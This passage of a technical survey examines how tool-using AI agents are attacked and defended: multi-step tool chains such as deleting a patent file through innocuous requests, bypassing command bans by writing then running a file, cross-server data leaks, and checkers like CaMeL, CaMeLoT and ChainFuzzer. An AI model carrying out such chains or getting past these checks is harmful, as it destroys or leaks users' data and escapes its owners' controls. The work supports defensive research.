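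*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested MCP-scan on 120 servers made malicious for the study, and the scanner flagged only four. This is weak evidence of how well MCP-scan detects toxic flows, because most of the attacks were in parts of the servers that it doesn't examine, and a toxic flow can arise even when none of the tools is malicious.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a related system with a measured false alarm rate. It searches for chains of limited length among the tools of a single server. A language model reads the tools' code and proposes connections between them, and fixed checks remove those that don't fit. In one chain, an agent gets around a ban on dangerous commands by writing them to a file with one tool and running the file with another.

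SCAN-MCP reported 8,422 chains in a collection of 10,121 servers. Zha and colleagues sampled 100 servers, tried to reproduce 20 of the reported chains in an isolated environment, and succeeded with 19. In all 19, the last tool needed the earlier steps to cause the harm. With only 20 reports tested, the true share of correct reports could be as low as about 75%. The test also doesn't measure how many chains SCAN-MCP missed, or whether an attacker could persuade an agent to make the calls. Not all of these chains were data leaks, so the result can't replace a test of toxic flow analysis.

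### Leaks that span several servers

The tools in a toxic flow can come from different servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, whose survey of 1,360 MCP servers first appeared in September 2025, found at least one of the three capabilities in 370 servers during live tests.

| Capability | Servers with only this capability | All servers with this capability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 121 | 128 |
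| Reads private data | 149 | 155 |
| Sends data over the network | 89 | 96 |

The paper describes the smaller figures as counts of servers with at least one tool of the given kind, but it also gives the larger totals, so the smaller figures appear to exclude servers with several capabilities. Either way, only two servers had all three capabilities. A user could easily combine all three by connecting a web reader, a file reader and an e-mail service, none of which would look dangerous if scanned separately.

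The live tests may have missed others, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain. Some also needed complicated software or didn't run reliably.

The researchers tried ten chains in Cursor, nine of which combined different servers. Eight of those nine leaked data at least once, as did the single-server chain. Of the 100 attempts, 36 succeeded. The researchers chose mainly popular servers and turned off human confirmation, so these figures show that such leaks are practical but not how often they would succeed against ordinary users.

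The chains that SCAN-MCP reported were all within single servers. This is consistent with the survey, because many harmful chains don't need all three capabilities. Writing a file and running it takes only two tools, and one server may well provide both. The survey's result applies to the theft of private data by an outsider who can reach the agent only through text it reads. For that attack, the company needs to check all the connected servers together, and check again when someone adds a new one.

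### When everything becomes private

Once an agent has read private data, anything it writes later might depend on that data, so a cautious system labels all of it private. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Checking many tools together makes it worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point as every piece of data being labelled "everything", which makes the labels useless.

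More detailed labels don't necessarily prevent this. Costa and colleagues describe a scheme in which each label is the set of people allowed to read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people in both sets may read the result. Suppose the support agent reads Dana's record, which Dana and the staff may see, and then Lee's record, which Lee and the staff may see:

{Dana, staff} ∩ {Lee, staff} = {staff}

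The agent can no longer reply to either customer, even to tell Lee when a parcel will arrive. With the simpler label P, the same problem arises after the agent reads a single record. The checker can then find a "leak" in almost any later reply, and an owner who sees only one counterexample at a time may never get to a serious one. Starting each ticket with an empty context would help, as long as the agent carries nothing over from earlier sessions.

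Another option is to divide the work among several agents, so that private data enters only some of their contexts. Gregory and colleagues simulated this with random tasks of 20 tool calls each and measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had received some.

With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, sending messages through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. The central agent accumulated labels from everything it passed on. Using more agents and assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents each lowered the share. But if every agent can communicate directly with every other, going from five agents to 20 increases the number of connections to monitor from ten to 190.

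No arrangement eliminated label creep. The simulation used no language models and didn't measure how many real tasks would fail, so it is mainly useful for comparing designs. Dividing the work also makes model checking harder, because the finite model needs separate labels for each agent's context.

Fides keeps some private data out of the language model's context by storing it in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. This works when the agent only has to move the data. If the next step depends on what the data says, the agent needs some of that information. Fides can then use a separate language model, which has no access to tools, to extract an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a full record, but it can still disclose a private fact, such as whether someone has paid.

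*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the broad labels but adds a check before data leaves. Its system, FlowSeal, tracks which private records the agent has read. It allows messages to trusted destinations and blocks those to untrusted ones. For destinations in between, a separate language model compares the message with any private records that the recipient isn't authorised to see. A general message about support groups could therefore go out even after the agent had read someone's diagnosis. But the decision again depends on a language model's judgement, and comparing the text wouldn't flag a reply that only said "Thank you".

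## Whether a checker would catch published attack chains

The support agent is an invented example, so a small finite model can be expected to capture its failures. A harder test is to determine which facts a finite model would need to reveal attack chains that researchers found by other methods. Li, He and colleagues (2025) published 483 such chains in *STAC*. Every tool call in a chain except the last looks harmless. The attacker is the agent's user or someone who has taken over the user's account, not a stranger whose text the agent reads.

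### The archive example

In one case, the attacker gets the agent to destroy the only copy of a patent application through three ordinary requests. The attacker asks it to compress the application into an archive to save space, then to delete the original, since the archive contains everything, and finally to delete all archives, since these are usually temporary files.

The definitions of escalation in the earlier sections don't cover this. The agent reads no outside text, so the support agent's variable U would stay false. Conflux would allow every call, because the user has permission to delete files. A checker would also find no violation in a model that records only whether a deletion was permitted.

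The checker can find the loss only if the model records which copies remain. Let O mean that the original exists and A that an archived copy exists. The policy is AG(O ∨ A), meaning that at least one copy always exists.

If the agent can delete any file at any time, the shortest counterexample has one call, which deletes the original. The attacker used three calls only to make the requests look reasonable to a language model. Suppose the company now adds a guard, so that the tool for deleting a single file refuses to delete the original unless an archived copy exists. The shortest counterexample then matches the published attack:

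| Call | Original exists | Archived copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No |
| Compress the document | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the original | No | Yes |
| Delete all archives | No | No |

The guard covers only one of the two deletion tools. If the company adds a similar guard to the tool that deletes archives, the last state becomes unreachable and the policy holds.

This policy would also stop a user from intentionally getting rid of a document, so the company has to specify which documents it must keep. Each of these documents adds two facts to the model, but the checker can examine the documents one at a time because the copies of one don't affect the copies of another.

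### How often the attacks succeed

Li and colleagues generated the attacks automatically in 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work. GPT-4.1 planned each chain, ran its calls in the environment and repaired any that failed. A second language model then wrote innocent-looking requests to go with the calls.

The researchers placed the early steps in the conversation history instead of having the agents under test carry them out. They gave the attacker up to three turns to obtain the final call. They argue that an attacker with access to an account could forge a history in the same way.

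The attacks succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three, averaged over eight language models. The final rate was above 90% for seven of the models. Magistral-Small rarely refused, but its final rate was 77.8%, mainly because it sometimes failed to complete the task. GPT-4.1 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and Li and colleagues have not yet compared its judgements with human ones.

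The chain accounts for only part of the attacks' success. In the 390 cases from the four largest environments, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, but a single request for the final step, with no history, succeeded 72.8%. A rule that checked only the last call might therefore stop many of these attacks.

Of the 483 chains, 409 have only two or three calls, so a bounded search wouldn't have to go deep to cover most of them.

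Li and colleagues tested five defences with GPT-4.1, all of which work by adding text to the agent's instructions.

| Defence | Success after one turn | Success after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text to set it apart from system instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent before acting | 79.3% | 87.0% |
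| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Add guidelines learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits was the most effective defence at first, but the attacker overcame most of its effect by trying again. Showing the attacker the exact text of a defence lowered the attacker's final success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The attacker then tried to argue around the defence, and those arguments gave the agent more reason to refuse than a natural continuation of the conversation did. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

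The attacks were less successful with real tools. When the attacker used live file and browser servers without knowing what data they held, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases with a prepared chain and in 12.5% when it had to improvise.

#### Results on newer models

In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the STAC method against four newer models in a simulated collection of 30 services and 914 tools. STAC caused harm in 6.0% of 250 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8, 9.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12.4% with GLM-5.2 and 14.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

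Better models are probably not the only reason for the lower rates. Jung and colleagues counted every candidate scenario, whereas Li and colleagues counted only chains that had already run successfully in the environment. Jung and colleagues also required that the user's request could be completed safely and that the user did not ask for the harm. A stronger attacker might also do better. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds the attack, reports that rewriting the requests whenever progress stalls makes the attack more effective.

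Checking a finite model of the 914 tools would produce the same results for all four agents, so a company using Claude Opus 4.8 would get reports of many chains that its agent usually avoids.

### A formal checker run on the STAC cases

No published study appears to have run a reachability search on the STAC cases. *CaMeLoT* uses a model checker, but its evaluation draws on AgentDojo. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, replaying all 483 chains through MonPoly. This program checks whether a recorded sequence of events satisfies a policy written in temporal logic. It can find a violation in a recorded chain, but it doesn't search for other chains that the same tools would allow.

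Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general policies. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- destroying data
- switching off a protection
- spending money
- sending data out
- changing a device or configuration

MonPoly flagged the final step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. The other 136 ended in actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar entry.

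Only six chains contained a call that looked like an approval, so in nearly every case the policies just flagged risky types of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same results.

Their figures support this. In 141 of the 483 cases, the harm depends on what a text says or on how the agent judged a tool's results, and MonPoly can't assess either. It flagged about 70% of those cases and 73% of the rest, so the policies evidently matched the type of action rather than what made it harmful.

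One of the few chains with an approval shows the opposite problem. The agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool to confirm the deletion and then deleted the entry. MonPoly raised no alarm because the approval came first. As in the archive example, a record of the approval doesn't show what the deletion destroyed.

STAC contains no harmless cases, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate. Kekatos and colleagues estimated one from recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The policies flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The false alarm rate was highest on the banking tasks, at 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve moving money.

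More specific facts helped. When the banking policy flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. (These figures are for the money policy alone, so they are lower than the banking figure for all five.)

However, an attacker could exploit the new fact by planting one line that looked like an account record, which made 94% of the flagged transfers pass. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by trusting a payee only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controlled the tool that answered the lookup could still bypass the check.

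### Testing compared with model checking

*ChainFuzzer* looks for harmful chains by running them. In March 2026, its developers reported results for 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, all using GPT-5.1. The program works in three steps:

1. It searches the tools' code for dangerous operations that a tool's input can reach, such as running a command or querying a database. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, either directly or through something stored in between, such as a file.
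2. It writes a request meant to make the agent follow each chain. If the agent does something else, the program revises the request and tries again.
3. It introduces a malicious input and checks whether the dangerous operation receives it.

A typical chain begins with a request to fix a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a supposed fix, saves it as a file and runs the file.

ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains and got the agents to follow 2,213 of them reliably. It confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them.

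The main advantage of testing is that a successful run shows that the chain works on the actual software. A failed run shows much less, because the chain may still work with a different request or malicious input. In a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request led the agent through the intended chain in 27% of runs, compared with 95% after revision. Even for vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, repeating the original malicious input worked in 18% of trials, while varying its form raised this to 89%.

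A model checker doesn't depend on finding the right wording, but a chain that it reports may be impossible in practice.

| | Testing | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The chains and inputs that somebody tries | Every chain in the model |
| What a reported chain means | The attack worked at least once | The model allows the attack |
| What a clean result means | The attempts failed | The modelled tools can't break the policy |
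| Main source of error | Attacks that nobody tried, or tried with the wrong wording | Missing or incorrect facts about the tools |

The two methods work well together, and ChainFuzzer already combines parts of both. Its first step deliberately includes too many connections, much as an over-approximation does, and the later steps test the results. But before any testing, a language model discards chains that seem implausible, so the final list could omit a real attack. When the developers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand, every connection was correct in 183. They didn't measure how many real chains the program had missed.

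The totals also do not give a false alarm rate, because several of the 2,388 chains may lead to the same vulnerability, and some attacks may have failed only because the test computer blocked a connection or lacked a password.

Jung and colleagues combine the methods in a similar way. Their program, X-AgentRed, asks a language model what each tool requires and what it changes, then builds a graph that links two tools if the first can provide something the second requires. It starts from a harmful outcome, follows links backwards at random and turns the resulting path into a realistic task. If the agent gets stuck, the program adds the missing requirement to the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps.

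X-AgentRed, which searches a graph of tools using random walks, caused harm in 19.2% of scenarios on average and used 41.5% of the tools, compared with 10.5% and 13.9% for STAC. The graph search thus found combinations that a language model didn't generate by itself. But random walks don't cover every path, so X-AgentRed can't show that the remaining tools are safe.

### Plans that break a data-protection rule

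*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, studies systems in which one language model divides a request among several agents. In one scenario, an employee asks for a live feed of customer account data so board members can view it on their own devices. The plan has three steps: retrieve the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside workspace. Company rules require a data-protection approval before publication, but the plan doesn't include one.

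The researchers generated 14 such requests about finance, security and personnel. Two safety classifiers passed all 42 individual steps. According to the paper's abstract, six kinds of classifier did so, but one of the others, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42. It also flagged 7 of 24 harmless steps, so its warnings weren't much use. A language model that checked single steps for policy violations found at least one in each of the 14 plans.

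Ahad and colleagues propose a Compositional Intent Verifier, a language model that reads the whole plan before any agent starts work. To reject a plan, it must cite the company rule the plan would break. It classified ten of the 14 plans as unsafe and the other four as uncertain.

The paper reports that the verifier, combined with a set of fixed rules, detected all ten confirmed attacks. However, a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier had judged it unsafe, so the perfect score follows from the definition. The verifier's acceptance of all eight harmless plans in the test is more informative, but eight plans are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 30%.

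The fixed rules provide better evidence, because they weren't part of the definition. They trace data through a plan and flag combinations such as a bulk retrieval followed by a transfer to an outside destination. They flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the eight harmless ones. A model checker could apply the same rules to every plan that the tools allow. But the rules identify these steps by keywords, so different wording can get past them. The researchers also simulated the agents instead of running the plans on a live system.

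### Which facts the chains need

None of these researchers sorted their cases by what a finite model would have to record, so the estimates below are inferred from the published categories, not from a review of every case.

| Source of the cases | A generic model is enough | Needs a task-specific fact | Not expressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 483 chains | About 99 | About 243 | About 141 |
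| *ChainFuzzer*, 365 vulnerabilities | 365 if users count as untrusted, otherwise 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Ahad and colleagues, 14 plans | About 8 | About 6 | 0 |

Here, a generic model is one that uses only permissions and labels that apply to any agent, such as private, untrusted or unsafe.

Li and colleagues assign each chain to one of ten kinds of agent mistake. To catch two of these, ignoring a known constraint and calling a tool with known problems, a checker mostly needs a permission table or a label on the tool. Five others depend on the task, because the checker's model must specify which information the agent needs first, which settings are acceptable or, as in the archive example, what a deletion would destroy.

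One of those five is the failure to make a necessary call, such as raising the alarm during a fire. A policy requiring the call to happen eventually would fail for every agent, because an untrusted proposer can always do nothing. The company could instead forbid other calls until the agent has raised the alarm.

The remaining three kinds are writing harmful text, trusting a wrong result and choosing badly among several results. A finite model can represent that the agent sent a message, but not whether the advice in it was dangerous. Flagging every message would catch some of these cases, but it would also flag a great many harmless messages.

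ChainFuzzer's vulnerabilities are the easiest to model, because they all involve untrusted input reaching a dangerous operation. The labels have to come from the tools' code and stay attached when one tool saves data for another to read later. The model also has to treat the user as a possible attacker, which makes sense when a company hosts the agent for strangers. In 225 of the 365 cases, the malicious input came from the user, so a model that labeled only outside content as untrusted would miss those cases.

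About eight of the plans that Ahad and colleagues studied send sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go without approval, so a checker would catch them using the labels "private" and "outside". The other six break more specific rules. Three of these concern personnel data, including combinations of fields that could identify someone even though the company permits each field separately. The checker can enforce such a rule only if somebody has listed the forbidden combination.

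These estimates probably overstate how many attacks model checking would catch, because it is much easier to choose the right fact to track after reading about an attack. A company that had never seen the archive example might not think to count copies of a document. Kekatos and colleagues ran a fairer test by choosing their action types before they measured the results, though they later corrected two matching errors. Their policies caught most of the STAC chains but were so broad that they also flagged almost a third of the harmless AgentDojo runs.

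## Reducing false alarms by checking a plan before it runs

The support agent makes the same three calls, read_ticket, read_record and reply, whether it answers an ordinary question about an order or leaks another customer's details. If the finite model records only the calls, a policy must forbid both runs or neither.

### Facts that separate a reply from a leak

Suppose the company replaces reply with send_email, a tool that takes an address and a message. Both runs still make the same calls, but with different arguments.

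| | Ordinary answer | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | read_ticket, read_record, send_email | read_ticket, read_record, send_email |
| Source of the address | The ticketing system's record of who opened the ticket | The text of the ticket |
| Fields in the message | Delivery date | Home address and payment details |

With these facts in the model, the policy can forbid an e-mail if the address came from the ticket's text or the message contains a field that isn't on an approved list.

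*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a rule that applies to a whole call either raises false alarms or misses attacks. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to their boss. The page must determine the message but not the recipient. A rule that blocks any call influenced by the page stops the e-mail the user asked for, and a rule that ignores the influence lets an injected instruction change the recipient. The paper's defence, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and requires a different level of trust for each role.

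Fan and colleagues tested PACT on nine ordinary calls and eight attacks, giving it the correct origin of every value. PACT allowed all the ordinary calls and blocked all the attacks. Their reimplementation of an earlier defence, CaMeL, also blocked all the attacks, but it blocked six of the ordinary calls too. The researchers designed the cases to show this difference, so its size means little.

A test on the AgentDojo benchmark was more realistic, because PACT had to infer the origins itself. With the three strongest models, PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack. PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the ordinary tasks, compared with about 30% for CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% for agents with no defence. The perfect security scores are only a small improvement, since the undefended agents already resisted at least 24 of the 27 attacks.

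Adding facts to the finite model isn't enough to remove the alarm. An untrusted proposer can still take the address from the ticket, so the checker will find a run that breaks even the more precise policy. The company can block such calls at run time, as PACT does, or have the agent commit to a plan that takes the address from the ticketing system. If other software enforces the plan, the checker only has to search the runs the plan allows.

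### CaMeL and CaMeLoT

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any data the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or an address, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that allows or denies the call. An instruction hidden in a ticket can't add a call to the plan, but it can change a value that the quarantined model extracts, so CaMeL still needs the policies.

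CaMeL applies a policy only when the agent is about to make the call. A plan can therefore fail at its last step, after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier ones. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds a model checker that examines the whole plan first. It works in four steps:

1. It turns the program into a finite model, with a state for each point in the plan. At an "if" statement, the model can take either branch. At a loop, it can go round again or leave.
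2. It labels each variable by origin. Constants in the plan are the most trusted, followed by values from the user, output from external tools and output from the quarantined model. A value derived from several others gets the least trusted of their labels.
3. It selects the CTL policies that concern the plan's tools and checks them with nuXmv, a successor to the NuSMV checker that SafeChain uses.
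4. If a policy fails, it describes the counterexample in ordinary language and asks the privileged model to repair the plan. It then checks the new plan, and stops after a fixed number of attempts.

#### The direct-message example

In one example, the agent has to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send him a message. The plan has three steps and a single path, so the finite model has only five states.

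| State | Step in the plan | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None |
| s0 | Read the messages in the "general" channel | The messages are untrusted |
| s1 | Ask the quarantined model to extract Bob's address | The address is untrusted |
| s2 | Send "Meeting at 3pm" to the address | The recipient is untrusted |
| Done | None | None |

The policy is AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted), where ⇒ means "implies". It fails at s2, and nuXmv returns the path to that state. The privileged model wrote the message as a constant, and the policy places no condition on it.

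CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the agent reads the channel, so it raises the alarm whether the channel contains Bob's real address or one that an attacker posted. A repaired plan could take the address from the user's request or a trusted directory. If neither contains it, no plan can satisfy the policy, and the agent can't do the task.

#### Where false alarms remain

CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted if its origin is uncertain at planning time. For example, a calendar event's description may come from the user or from someone else, and the source is not known until the agent reads the event. This rule avoids trusting an attacker's text, but it also blocks some safe plans.

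Leaving branch conditions out of the finite model also causes false alarms. Suppose the support agent's plan sends an e-mail only if the address in the ticket matches the one in the customer's record. The model doesn't include the result of this comparison, so the checker still treats the address as untrusted and rejects the plan.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a plan checker that keeps the conditions. One of its policies for an airline agent requires the agent, before cancelling a reservation, to check that same reservation and confirm that the passenger has not already flown. A CaMeLoT policy that records only that an earlier call was made would accept the plan whatever the check found.

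SOTERIA verifies plans with Dafny, an automated program verifier, and uses a monitor to block forbidden calls at run time. In tests on 207 tasks, the agents never violated a policy. The monitor was designed to ensure this, so task completion is more informative. On average, the agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative. When the monitor blocked a call, the agent could look for another route in the plan.

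### What CaMeLoT's tests measured

CaMeLoT fully covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on information available only at run time. CaMeLoT also leaves the distinction between public and private data to CaMeL, since the list of people who may read a file can change before the agent opens it. CaMeLoT could therefore check in advance whether the support agent would break its policy against escalation, but not whether it would break its policy against leaks.

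The developers compared the two systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the plans.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both passed the task | 42 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Both allowed a plan that didn't accomplish the task | 22 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed the task | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed the task | 7 |

These tasks contained no injected attacks, so the 17 that both systems blocked were all legitimate requests. Repair might have allowed some of them, but the developers enabled it only when a plan used an operation that CaMeLoT didn't support. They also didn't check a model of the whole tool catalogue for comparison, so the test can't show how many false alarms planning removes.

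A second test involved an agent that investigates security alerts. The developers wrote seven policies and a plan that violated each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This mainly shows that CaMeLoT can check the kinds of policy it was built for. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, including one for a user who asked the agent to skip the approval step.

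One of the seven policies requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AF means that something eventually happens on every path. As with the fire alarm in the previous section, a model with an untrusted proposer can't satisfy this policy if the agent can create a ticket. A plan fixes what happens next, so it can satisfy the policy.

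CaMeLoT can also derive policies from the user's request, such as one that lets the agent change only what the user asked it to. It identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. A policy that leaves out a necessary tool would block a good plan, and that error could matter as much as missing a harmful plan.

#### Evidence about attacks

Neither test included an attacker who planted text for the agent to read, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed against CaMeLoT. Tests of related systems provide some evidence.

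*SPA* checks a complete plan for confidentiality and for integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence sensitive actions. No attack succeeded against it in the AgentDojo test, but the checks reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate plans pass a tool's output to a more sensitive action. SPA does not have its planner repair rejected plans. CaMeLoT's repairs could recover some of the lost tasks, and its feedback comes from the plan and the policies, before the agent has read any untrusted data.

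Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which one agent can call another. They built an attack that worked even though every agent used CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data became part of another's trusted request. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to zero when the agents passed along the data's origin. CaMeLoT also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so checking each agent's plan separately could miss the same kind of attack.

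### Composing tool policies at the start of a session

A company can also narrow the model by limiting which tools an agent may use together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Microsoft that does this before a session starts. Each tool has a policy that specifies how sensitive its data is, whether it can send data out, and where it may run. The system combines these into one policy for the session, always using the strictest value, so adding a tool can tighten the policy but never relax it.

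The system has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. Taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that can send it out. Schneider and colleagues tested every pair and triple of the 16 policies that govern their 32 tools.

| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
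|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures are not false alarm rates, because the researchers didn't determine which combinations a legitimate task would need. They also depend heavily on the catalogue. In clearance mode, all 25 permitted pairs combine policies with the same sensitivity level, and the e-mail policy is incompatible with every other policy.

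For the support agent, read_record handles confidential data and reply sends data out, so both modes would refuse a session that includes both tools. This prevents the leak but also stops the agent from answering questions about orders. The company could give the agent only read_ticket and reply for general questions, and use a different process for anything that requires a customer's record. Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking by arguing that a company can correct a policy that is too strict but can't undo a leak.

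Pairwise checks can miss a conflict among three tools. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. The system avoids this mistake by combining all the tools' policies at once.

The first phase uses only the declared sensitivity of each tool and can't determine which files the agent will open, so a second phase runs during the session. This second phase tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read and ends the session if the agent then tries to send data out against the policy. In one example, an agent reads employees' salaries from a database and tries to upload a file to the cloud. Under the published rules, the first phase would already have refused this combination of tools, so the example illustrates how the tracking works but doesn't show what the second phase adds.

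### Reading untrusted text after the sensitive action

Reordering a plan's steps is sometimes enough to avoid an alarm. Under Conflux's permission rule, an agent may lose permissions with each document it reads. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore propose exposure planning, which orders reads and actions so that the agent has the permissions it needs at each step.

Suppose a staff member asks the support agent to share a folder with a contractor and summarise the day's tickets. If the agent reads the tickets first, Conflux refuses the share, because strangers may have influenced it. If the agent shares the folder first, Conflux allows it, and the agent can still summarise the tickets. A checker given the second plan finds no escalation, because share_folder comes before read_ticket on the plan's only path.

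Reordering the steps doesn't always help. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider a task with two documents and two actions. One document comes from principal A, who may perform only the first action, and the other from principal B, who may perform only the second. An agent that reads both documents first can't perform either action. They suggest that it read A's document, perform the first action, then read B's document and perform the second. But their own rule would still forbid the second action, because A has already influenced the run and has no permission for that action. It would have to run in a separate branch that has never read A's document, which their method also allows. If one action needs both documents, neither reordering nor dividing the work is enough.

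Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested exposure planning only in finite models, without a language model. Some evidence from working agents suggests that planning around a policy helps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes the security policy into account. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier defences that enforced the same policy but did not use it in planning.

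### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Plans work best when the user's request determines the steps. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), earlier researchers applied plan-first defences only to simple environments with a few well-defined actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that most realistic agents generate plans in response to what they find, and that static analysis can't verify such plans.

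The support agent has this problem from its first call, but the company could combine its plans for common requests, such as delivery questions and refunds, into one plan with a branch for each. The quarantined model would then choose the branch, and an attacker could word a ticket to trigger the wrong one. But CaMeLoT's model allows every branch regardless of its condition, so a policy that holds in the model holds whichever branch the attacker triggers. A request that fits no branch would have to go to a person.

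Plans with a branch for every situation can become very large. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. Attackers could still steer the agents along branches in the plan, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to close.

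The alternative is to revise the plan during the task. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kaer* that a plan covering every possibility becomes either too complicated to analyse or too permissive to be safe. Kaer starts with a minimal plan for several agents and changes it only when a step fails. The agent that failed chooses a reason from a fixed list, so it can't send the planner free-text instructions. The planner then repairs the remaining steps using a fixed set of operations, and Kaer checks the new plan against its policies before continuing.

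On a benchmark built for this purpose, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks with one version of GPT-5.6 and 88.0% with another. ControlValve, an earlier defence that keeps replanning within its original policy, blocked 69.8% and 80.4%, respectively. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks. Most attacks that succeeded against Kaer used false or harmful output from an agent, which the basic version doesn't check.

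A model checker used this way would have to start each search from the agent's current state, including the labels on everything the agent has read. Otherwise, the agent could read a customer's record under one plan and send its contents to a stranger under a later one, even though each plan passed its own check.

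## Effects and channels missing from the model

Checking a plan reduces false alarms by excluding steps the agent won't take. But a finite model can also lack a step the real system can take, and the checker may then report that a policy holds when it doesn't.

### A heater that opens a window

In a home automation example from Hsu and colleagues, one rule turns on the heater when the temperature is too low, and another opens a window when it is high enough. Neither rule mentions the other's device, but the heater can warm the room until the window opens. SafeChain builds its dependency graph from the rules alone, so the graph has no arrow from the heater to the temperature.

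This omission doesn't always matter. If SafeChain's predicted temperature range for the next short period includes the temperature at which the window opens, the checker finds the open window even though the model leaves out what warmed the room. But suppose the room is at 17 degrees, the window opens at 24, and SafeChain predicts a range of 15 to 19. The model then has no state in which the window opens, although the heater could warm the room to 24 degrees within minutes.

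A wider range wouldn't help SafeChain detect data leaks. Suppose passers-by can see the window, and the heater runs only when someone is home. An open window then suggests that someone is home. But the two copies of the house that SafeChain compares always have the same temperatures, so the window opens in both or in neither, and SafeChain reports no leak. Hsu and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.

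#### Slow effects and delayed rules

The checker in *TAPInspector* includes physical effects of this kind. It uses a handwritten list of what common devices do, for example that a heater brings a room to 25 degrees in ten minutes. It also accounts for delays and for rules that run at the same time.

The speed of an effect can change which rules run. Suppose one rule turns on the heater below 10 degrees, another opens the window above 20, and a third turns off the heater above 26. If the model lets the temperature jump straight past 26, the last two rules run together and the heater turns off. In a real house, the window opens first, and the cold air may keep the room below 26 degrees, so the heater stays on. TAPInspector finds this problem because its model makes the temperature pass through every value that appears in a rule.

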